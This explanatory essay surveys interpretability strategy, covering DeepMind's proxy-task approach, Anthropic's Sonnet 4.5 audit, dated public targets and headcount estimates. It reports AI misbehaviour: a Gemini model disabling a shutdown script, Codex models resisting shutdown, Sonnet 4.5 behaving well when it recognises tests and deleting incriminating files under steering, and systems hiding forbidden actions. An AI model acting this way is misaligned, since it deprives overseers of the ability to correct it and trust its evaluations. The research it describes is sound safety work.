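The team considers a proxy task good only if succeeding at it would make them believe they had made progress towards the North Star.

How much a pass on a proxy task should count depends partly on how often useless methods also pass. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new lie detector would work on future models. If 80 per cent of useful detectors and 60 per cent of useless ones pass the proxy task, a pass raises that chance only to 36 per cent. If just 10 per cent of useless detectors pass, it rises to 77 per cent. These figures are invented, and in practice researchers have to guess how often a useless method would pass, so two careful people could disagree about whether a task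 is a good proxy. The team says there are valid reasons to be suspicious of its own task on natural lying.

A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers might use an explanation of why a model behaves deceptively to predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, then try that change. The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour. In its view, showing that an SAE feature labelled "evaluation awareness" has some causal effect is weaker evidence than showing that a vector made from test-related prompts makes a model blackmail people more often.

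Researchers may still start from curiosity, as long as they look for a proxy task afterwards. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, for example, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could also do this fairly well if someone started the sentence, so perhaps training had mainly taught the model when to go back. To test this, Venhoff and Arcuschin let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

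The team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. If an exploration hasn't produced a proxy task, the team recommends extending it only once, for a fixed period.

### Simple methods first

The team also recommends what it calls method minimalism, which means trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only if these fail.

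Its example is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal. The model learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem, but it could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did. This could look like an AI trying to preserve itself. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without using any white-box methods.

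Changing the prompt tested the explanation, which would otherwise have been only a plausible reading of the transcript. But the explanation may not hold for other models. Palisade, a research group that studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted after the same clarification. The DeepMind team couldn't investigate why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

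Under this approach, the team counts success with a black-box method as success. Its scope now includes any work that either uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour, whereas mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense does both. This makes sense for a team that wants to be useful, but the team's record will be a weaker measure of progress in interpretability, since it could solve all its proxy tasks by reading transcripts.

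### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. In the DeepMind team's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

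The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which Anthropic published with the model, supports both figures, but only for one set of 100 prompts. Each described an invented situation meant to draw the model into misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence against itself. More than 80 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's answers included a statement that it was probably being tested, and none included a misaligned action.

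The researchers then tried 14 steering vectors. Four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, they recorded the model's activations, *h*, at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and at the end of "The following is a real scenario." The vector is the difference:

*v* = *h*(fictional) − *h*(real).

During the test, they subtracted a multiple of it at every token:

steered activation = *h* − α*v*.

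This should push the model towards treating the situation as real. A small α has no visible effect, and a large one makes the model incoherent. The other ten vectors were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

All 14 vectors made the model say less often that it was in a test. Their effect on misaligned actions varied. Most vectors gave a rate of 1 to 5 per cent or none at all, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. The DeepMind figure is therefore close to the maximum. Anthropic also tried other sets of prompts, where the effect was smaller or absent:

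| Test | Said it was a test, without steering | Misaligned, without steering | Misaligned, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% misaligned |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% misaligned |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on certain tests. The rate of research sabotage fell from over 40 per cent in Sonnet 4 to zero in Sonnet 4.5, and steering raised it by only a few percentage points. The DeepMind team writes that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment, which is a stronger claim than the system card supports.

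### Did the steering reveal misalignment or cause it?

Anthropic also steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features, to check whether pushing a model's activations in any direction makes it behave badly. These reduced talk of testing less than the deliberately chosen directions did and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the direction matters. The random features had the same strength as the other SAE features, but the vectors made from prompt pairs varied in strength. The control is a looser match for those vectors, and the DeepMind team reports that a vector from a single pair of prompts worked best.

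The sample was also small. A rate of 8 in 100 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 per cent, so the test can't show that the steered model was better behaved than Sonnet 4. Picking the highest of 14 results probably exaggerates the effect somewhat.

A harder problem is that a vector can represent more than its label suggests. If "fictional" and "ethical" overlap in the model's activations, subtracting one may weaken the other and so cause misbehaviour that the model would never show without steering. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the SAE features concern good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. In one scenario, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made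 the model take every available action without thinking about ethics, or may simply have damaged its reasoning a little.

That scenario also contains some of the best evidence for silent evaluation awareness. Without steering, the model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. Steering the model away from the idea of testing still changed its behavior, so the idea may have influenced the refusal without appearing in the text.

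Anthropic looked for the same influence without steering, using 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model that misbehaved slightly more often. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished aligned answers from misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness may therefore have contributed to good behaviour, but it explained little of the variation between answers.

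The DeepMind team thinks the case shows that partial understanding can be enough. Researchers did not have to trace a circuit for evaluation awareness, or know exactly what the vectors represented, to find that the 0 per cent result was unreliable, which was valuable to know before a release. But without deeper understanding, nobody can treat 8 per cent as the model's true rate of misalignment, because the vector may have changed something besides evaluation awareness.

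The team also points out that SAEs, after years of effort, did not beat a vector made from two short prompts. This is a fair criticism of SAEs as a source of steering vectors, but they also contributed in other ways. Anthropic used an SAE to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one, and found that features for fake or fictional content were among those that had grown most on several of the misalignment tests. This was one of two findings that made evaluation awareness the investigation's main subject. In longer automated audits, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, as did suppressing at least one other direction.

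### Repeating the method on later models

Hua, a researcher who has studied this kind of steering, reports that when Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.5, steering again reduced how often the model mentioned tests but barely changed its rate of misalignment. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on invented temptations very similar to those in Sonnet 4.5's main test, which may have taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise them. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5's good behaviour depended less on the thought that it was being tested.

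The steering may also have failed to remove awareness that the model didn't express. Hua would have been more confident if Anthropic had reduced mentions of testing to zero, perhaps by steering at several layers. A commenter replied that this might only make the model mention tests less while it still recognised them. It is hard to distinguish these possibilities with the proxy task because the easiest thing to measure is what the model says. Hua and his colleagues avoided this problem by training models to behave differently in tests and in real use, then steering them to show their real-use behaviour during a test. They knew what behaviour to look for only because they had trained it into the models.

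The underlying problem has continued in a later model, Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that it mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations seem to largely separate tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind approach, describes this as a risk for the whole framework. The DeepMind team gives its own example, a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss any model that lied more carefully.

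The Sonnet 4.5 audit could have gone wrong in the same way. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering, told the DeepMind researchers that it would be bad to search for the vector that produces the most misalignment. Such a search would favour vectors that themselves cause misbehaviour. Researchers should instead optimise for suppressing evaluation awareness and use the misalignment rate only as a measurement. Anthropic didn't completely separate optimisation from measurement, because it adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest observable effects without much loss of coherence.

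The DeepMind team's remedy is to keep looking for flaws in its own proxies, for instance by testing on different data, and to replace a task that no longer tracks the North Star. This is sensible advice, but it depends on noticing the failure, and some failures may appear only in the future models that the proxy stands in for. A commenter on the post gave the example of prefilling, which draws secrets out of current models because they have no defense against it. A more capable model could learn to detect it, so the commenter suggested building that defense into today's test models. One of the post's authors replied that such models were acceptable for testing one specific prediction, but preferred real models where a good proxy exists.

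### Whether practical tests starve basic science

The researcher Richard Ngo made a broader objection in a comment on the Google DeepMind post. He argued that choosing projects by their expected impact, or by whether they will prove useful within ten years, discourages people from doing important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. Ngo thinks it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help.

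Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thinks it can greatly reduce the risk from AI even if no one understands intelligence from first principles. Ngo did not deny that engineering might reduce the risk, but he argued that work which isn't trying to do something principled can easily do harm as well as good, so its benefits depend on luck. He also worried that a goal such as stopping models from acting differently in tests could turn into collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

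Newton and Darwin are weak evidence here because people remember the scientists whose curiosity paid off. A fair comparison would include those whose curiosity led nowhere, and nobody has counted them. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagree about how much. It argues that most interpretability researchers already favour this kind of work, so an additional researcher would do more good working on practical problems. This argument depends on what researchers are doing now, which the team admits it finds hard to judge.

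David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability group, also defended curiosity. When the organisers of a workshop asked for his opinion of the post, he compared the field's situation to a transformation that the Venetian glassmakers of Murano went through in the 17th century (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025).

The Sonnet 4.5 case gives Ngo's side some support. According to Lindsey, it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Another project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's usual persona. The researchers asked only afterwards whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The DeepMind team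 attributes his success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is nearly always something interesting to find. Most researchers don't have this access, so the argument for deadlines is stronger for them.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a team can't judge its work on both understanding and results, because results will come to dominate. White-box methods take more effort to use than black-box ones but have to beat them on the same tasks, so teams continue whatever work passes that comparison, whether or not it explains anything. The DeepMind team can reply that some of its proxy tasks test understanding, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. These tasks help, but method minimalism favours the easiest way to make a correct prediction, which is often to read the model's reasoning.

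### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose study of GPT-4 showed how much performance an SAE could lose, published a reply four days after the DeepMind post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares practical methods to debugging a program with print statements, which each reveal a little and may together give the programmer a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He argues that understanding a model's mechanism would similarly help when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that the model is honest or that it is scheming.

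He also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so a safety method may fail without warning if developers know only that it works. Knowing why it works gives them a better idea of which changes would break it.

Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. He proposes replacing a model's activations with values simulated from the explanations, or applying causal scrubbing, and checking whether the model still performs as well. The strictest versions score every existing method at exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. He admits that this creates a bad incentive, because a result on a stricter measure can look no more impressive than older work.

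As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 with his team's recent work on sparse circuits. The older circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this by training new models designed to be easy to interpret. Gao thinks the techniques could extend to existing models. Until someone does this, the comparison shows that researchers can build small networks that are easier to understand, but it is weaker evidence that they are getting better at understanding ordinary ones.

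A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether anyone could reach the goal. To be sure of the answer to even one question, the commenter argued, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would accept an answer that is merely more reliable, the commenter saw little reason to call his approach ambitious instead of pragmatic. Another commenter defended the ambition, arguing that simple monitors are limited. Using a monitor to correct a model gives the model an incentive to hide what the monitor detects, while a fuller explanation might be harder to evade and might show what to fix.

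Gao and the DeepMind team disagree mostly about which evidence should count before either approach has succeeded. The DeepMind team wants even ambitious research to show its value on tasks, whereas Gao would accept a rising score for faithfulness. His proposed measures are much stricter than the reconstruction scores that misled SAE researchers, so the past failures of those scores are only weak evidence against his measures. But when every method scores zero, researchers can't tell which is closest, and the weaker measures they use in the meantime could mislead them again.

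### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the best-known advocate of breaking networks down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components and describing how these interact. It now focuses more on research that should affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

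One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors will have to read activations.

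Another reason is that researchers now have real incidents to explain. Lindsey mentions that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. The team has put significant effort into such investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. It also wants to help Anthropic predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

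The two main applied directions are to monitor models for misalignment they don't express in words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Basic research continues on model cognition and on generalisation, which is how learning in some situations affects a model's behaviour in others. Some of the new work describes cognition at different levels of abstraction, so it doesn't have to start by listing every component.

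### How the two changes differ

Both teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards present-day safety problems, but for different reasons. The DeepMind team emphasised how little the ambitious programme had delivered and how much more interesting models had become. Lindsey emphasises that safety work now needs interpretability.

Their views of written reasoning also differ. The DeepMind team found it a remarkably convenient source of evidence in 2025, and the shutdown investigation depended on it. Lindsey worries that it may be getting less reliable. Method minimalism can accommodate this change because it permits more complex methods when simple ones fail, but a researcher may not notice the failure. A transcript that omits the real reason for an action can look just as convincing as one that includes it, so reading transcripts first is safe only if researchers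 also check them another way.

The two teams' time horizons are closer than they seem. The DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, but it gives particular weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. It uses its two-week limit to decide whether to continue an exploration, not as a deadline for useful results. Anthropic's team expects its research to affect safety work in 6 to 18 months.

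Two leading teams reached similar conclusions, which is some evidence that complete reverse-engineering would not soon produce useful results, but not strong evidence that it is impossible. The teams' judgements were not independent, since they knew each other's work well and Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind post. Both teams also work at companies with urgent safety problems, where they have to weigh a method that might take ten years against one that could help with the next release.

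Progress on Anthropic's new directions should be easier to measure than progress toward full understanding. The company can measure how many known incidents a monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. If researchers trace a behaviour to part of the training data, they can remove that data, retrain a model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Such tests use real failures, so they rely less on a proxy than tests that use a planted goal. A monitor that finds nothing is the hardest to evaluate, because nobody has a list of the unspoken misalignment it should have caught.

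## Public targets with dates

Leaders of the field have also set dated public targets for interpretability as a whole. A dated target has an advantage over a benchmark score because everyone can see when the target has been missed, but only if people agreed beforehand on what would count as success.

### Amodei's scan and the 2027 goal

The best-known target comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in April 2025. He compares the aim of the research to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. A developer would scan a new model, train away the problems the scan revealed and then scan it again, much as a doctor might scan a patient before and after prescribing a drug.

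Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He also wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a goal, not a forecast, and it is less demanding than what he bet on, so Anthropic could miss it without Amodei losing his bet. He worried that 5 to 10 years might be too long, since AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

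His optimism came mostly from recent work on circuits and from Anthropic's first auditing game. But he wrote that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them.

The comparison with medicine leaves out that doctors can check a scan's results. Surgery or the later course of the illness shows which patients had a tumour, so doctors can learn how often MRI misses one. Researchers have no comparable way to check what they find about a model's hidden goals unless someone planted those goals.

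Scanning again after treatment is also harder than it sounds, because the second scan would have to distinguish a problem that training has removed from one that it has only suppressed. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda gave a relevant example in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. David Bau's group had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned out the old fact. If someone wrote "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer "Rome".

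### A way to score the 2027 goal

Amodei didn't propose a test for the goal, and someone would have to define at least three of its words to judge whether it had been met. In the same essay, he argued that governments shouldn't yet make companies scan their models, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

"Problems" is the hardest term to define. Amodei says the eventual scan would identify tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Models also make many small factual errors, and if each one counted as a problem, a method could detect most problems and still miss the only serious one. It makes more sense to count types of problem, and only those serious enough to delay a release.

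"Most" has to mean more than half of the types. A method could meet that threshold and still miss every kind of deception, which is what people most want interpretability to detect, so deception needs its own requirement.

"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as detections, since an auditor who accuses every model will never miss a problem.

One possible scoring would work like this:

1. Outside experts choose 20 types of serious problem. For each type, several teams train ten models to have it, using different methods, which gives 200 flawed models.
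2. The teams also produce 100 normal models, with a similar amount of harmless extra training.
3. Auditors who don't know which models are flawed give one answer for each, either a named problem or a clean result.
4. A type counts as reliably detected if the auditors name it correctly in at least nine of its ten models. They must do this for at least 11 of the 20 types, including most of those that involve deception.
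5. They may raise at most one false alarm on the 100 normal models.
6. Other auditors repeat the exercise without access to the models' internals.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but their consequences can be calculated. A method that detects a given type of problem only 60 per cent of the time would reach nine out of ten about once in 20 attempts, so weak methods would seldom pass by luck. One false alarm in 100 would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent. Amodei's wording doesn't require the comparison in the last step, but without it nobody could tell whether the auditors would have found the problems anyway by talking to the models.

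Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so Anthropic could keep a second score for natural flaws. Whenever users or investigators found a serious problem in a released model, Anthropic could check whether the audit before release had reported it. This score would miss any problem that nobody finds.

Published results fall well short of this standard. The best tool on AuditBench, a black-box one, succeeded in only 58 per cent of audits, even with ten guesses allowed. Better tools or more skilful auditors might do much better, but reaching nine out of ten with a single guess would require a large improvement. The deadline is also vague, because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

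### Ho's prediction for 2028

Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, went further in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast recorded soon after Amodei's essay appeared. The host introduced him as predicting that people will "fully decode" neural networks by 2028. Ho's own wording was looser. The host asked whether researchers would ever feel that they confidently understood a network's features, circuits and weights, and if so in what year. Ho said they could, though the answer might not look like features and circuits and might need a new idea of a model's basic units of computation. He then said "hold me to this" and predicted that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out".

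Ho's prediction would be hard to judge. The question was about when researchers would feel confident, and they could be wrong. Ho also didn't specify what they would understand, so almost any popular new theory of neural networks might qualify. If "all" is meant literally, the prediction is extremely demanding, since ARC has yet to explain a network with 432 parameters to its own satisfaction.

Ho did describe a way to measure progress. He said researchers can already explain some percentage of a network by reconstructing it from its features, and can keep raising that percentage. But reconstruction misled SAE researchers. He makes a better argument about scale, which is that Goodfire uses language models to label what it finds inside other models, so its tools should improve as the models do. This could keep labelling manageable, but the labels would still need testing.

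A stricter version of Ho's prediction, using Ryan Greenblatt's standard, would be that by the end of 2028 researchers can account for 90 per cent of the optimisation that went into a current model. People could check this claim, though Ho might reasonably say it isn't what he meant.

### Nanda's doubts about high reliability

Nanda (2025) replied to Amodei's essay within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doesn't expect current lines of research, in interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether a superintelligent system is safe. He wrote in a personal capacity, seven months before his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim.

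Nanda was answering an argument he used to accept, that only interpretability can show whether an AI is honest. According to this argument, a sufficiently clever deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear, but should find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda thinks this holds black-box methods to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has serious problems of its own, such as superposition and the error in its best tools, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Researchers who find no deception may also have missed it. Wiblin raised the same worry in the interview, saying that even if researchers understood 90 or 99 per cent of a model, the deception could be in the rest, and that a new model might deceive in a way that earlier ones never did.

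Nanda first presented the post as refuting the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception. He later added a correction because Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly make that claim. The two men disagree less than the post's title suggests. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, which is far more than Amodei's target of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" requires.

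The table shows how much difference this makes if 5 models in 100 have a serious problem. It simplifies by applying Nanda's figure to detection alone. The last column gives the number of flawed models an auditor would have to catch in a row to demonstrate the detection rate with 95 per cent confidence.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged models that have a problem | Cleared models that have a problem | Catches in a row needed |
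|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 14% | 2.6% | 6 |
| 90% | 5% | 49% | 0.55% | 29 |
| 99.9% | 5% | 51% | 0.006% | 2,995 |

An auditor at the level of the middle row would be very useful. A clean result would cut the chance of a serious problem from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, although half of all alarms would still be false. In practice, no one could show that a method had reached the bottom row, even if it had, because the test would need 3,000 different and realistic flawed models, and AuditBench has only 56. High reliability may therefore be impossible to demonstrate, whether or not it is possible to achieve, which supports Nanda's conclusion by a different route from his own.

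Some readers of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* thought it was too pessimistic. One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. Another accepted this in principle but knew of no explanation that captured more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model that it covered. A different objection was that asking a model about its goals, a black-box method, may work better in experiments than on a real product, because companies put far more effort into making a released chatbot sound friendly than researchers put into how a model organism sounds. The product's internals could therefore be a more reliable source than its answers.

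Nanda isn't very sure of his forecast. A change in how companies train language models could make it wrong, and he says he can't reason well about what large numbers of human-level AI researchers might discover.

### One layer among several

He still wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect defences, alongside methods such as reading a model's written reasoning, tempting it to reveal its intentions and questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

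The value of adding another detection method depends on whether it misses the same models as the existing ones. Suppose that black-box tests catch 80 per cent of deceptive models and interpretability catches 60 per cent. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent and catch 92 per cent. If interpretability catches only models that the black-box tests also catch, the total stays at 80 per cent. Adding a method can also increase false alarms, since two methods that each wrongly flag 5 per cent of normal models could together flag almost 10 per cent.

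Interpretability's own detection rate therefore matters less to a developer than the share it catches of the problems that other methods miss. There is some reason to expect this share to be above zero, because activations can reveal evaluation awareness, as they did in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody has measured the share across a range of serious problems, although Anthropic set itself a goal that came close to requiring such a measurement.

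### Anthropic's roadmap goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most of them with dates. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will push its own departments to cooperate and show other companies what to aim for. On 19 February 2026 it set a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", due on 1 October. The constitution sets out the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

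Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's completed or changed goals, preserves the full wording. In part of the goal, the company said it would aim to use interpretability in its alignment assessments of new models in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had moderate confidence in achieving the parts that involved interpretability and high confidence in the rest. One risk it mentioned was that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before release. A revision on 10 July changed only the rules for updating the public constitution.

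Anthropic published its assessment on 19 October:

| What Anthropic planned | What it reported |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done |
| Check a sample of training data against the constitution | Done at first, then dropped as a routine because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed |
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Now an important part of them, with evidence in all recent system cards |
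| Get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | No result given |
| Thoroughly red-team its arguments that the models are aligned | Done with model organisms, but less extensively than intended |

The assessment does not settle the main test of interpretability. Evidence in a system card shows that researchers used a method on that model, but they might have reached the same conclusions from the model's behaviour. Regular evidence of this kind partly addresses the worry about time, because Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models.

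Anthropic could have answered the test in at least two ways. It could have compared its assessments of the same model organisms with and without interpretability, or listed in each system card the findings that behavioural tests had missed. The steering results from the Sonnet 4.5 audit would have belonged on such a list, but they date from 2025, before Anthropic set the goal.

Another goal in the same archive had a clear result. Anthropic planned to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed everything found by participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for discoveries. It compared the two on 8 questions and 3 generations of its safety classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours instead of weeks or months. Finding jailbreaks is easier to score than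 finding hidden goals, because a jailbreak visibly works or doesn't. But the jailbreak goal also included a specific benchmark, while "meaningful signal" came with no amount or method of comparison.

Anthropic marked the jailbreak goal as completed and the constitution goal as retired. It said it wants more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment, and it promised to publish more of its thinking. The roadmap also says that Anthropic will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it can't carry them out. Nothing in its explanation suggests that it did so here, but outsiders can't tell whether the interpretability part succeeded, failed or went unmeasured. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that it did less red-teaming than planned and for keeping the old wording public.

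The roadmap of 19 October added dated goals for security and policy but had none for alignment, and it didn't include Amodei's 2027 goal. Anthropic thinks AI might be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by then. This commits it to holding audits but doesn't specify how many problems they should detect.

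### How much weight the evidence carried with outside reviewers

Alignment assessments matter most when Anthropic has to argue that its models won't cause a catastrophe. In February it wrote in the roadmap that its assessment methods and monitoring were enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. By August it had raised its rating for the wider risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

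Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability supplies part of the evidence for only the last of these four reasons. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the behavioural part of the assessment and make evidence from model internals more important.

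METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

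This judgement covers the whole argument, not only interpretability. Still, if the alignment assessment had provided strong evidence, the reviewers wouldn't have needed to rely so heavily on what the models were unable to do. As models become more capable, their limits will provide less reassurance, and the argument will have to rely more on evidence about what models are inclined to do.

The review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the written evidence supported the rating, but they couldn't rerun the audits. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

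Reviewers also lack a common standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game it. Neither the 2027 goal nor the phrase "meaningful signal" is standardised enough for anyone to cleanly verify or falsify.

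Anthropic has since promised to embed independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. These evaluators could run the same audit with and without interpretability tools, then publish the number of problems found and false alarms raised in each case.

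## Estimating how many people and how much money interpretability gets

Missing a target means something different if a hundred people were working towards it than if ten thousand were. Nobody keeps an official count of interpretability researchers, and the companies that employ many of them rarely publish what they spend. The available estimates come from a few people who search websites, papers and grant databases, each using a different method. Their estimates of money are much worse than their estimates of headcount, which suggest that the field had at least a hundred full-time researchers in 2025, and probably a few hundred.

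### A headcount by organisation

Stephen McAleese, who has estimated the size of the AI safety field since 2022, published the most detailed list of AI safety organisations in September 2025. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. He found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. The list for technical AI safety has 70 entries and a stated total of 645 FTEs, but the entries add up to 649.

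Each organisation gets a single label. Ten have the label "interpretability":

| Group | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Goodfire | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 12 |
| Timaeus | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 5 |
| Tilde | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 4 |
| Simplex | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2 |
| Total | 122 |

This makes interpretability about 19 per cent of the field (122 / 645). More than half of the 122 work at two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, so the result depends heavily on how McAleese classified them.

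Anthropic is the bigger problem, because all 40 of its people count as interpretability researchers even though the company also has safety teams working on other things, such as evaluations, control and the character of its models. At Google DeepMind, the count misses interpretability researchers, because all 30 people fall under "miscellaneous", including Neel Nanda's interpretability team. OpenAI's 15 are under "LLM safety", although it also has an interpretability team. The UK AI Security Institute's 50 are under "evals", although some of them use models' internals to detect deliberate underperformance on tests.

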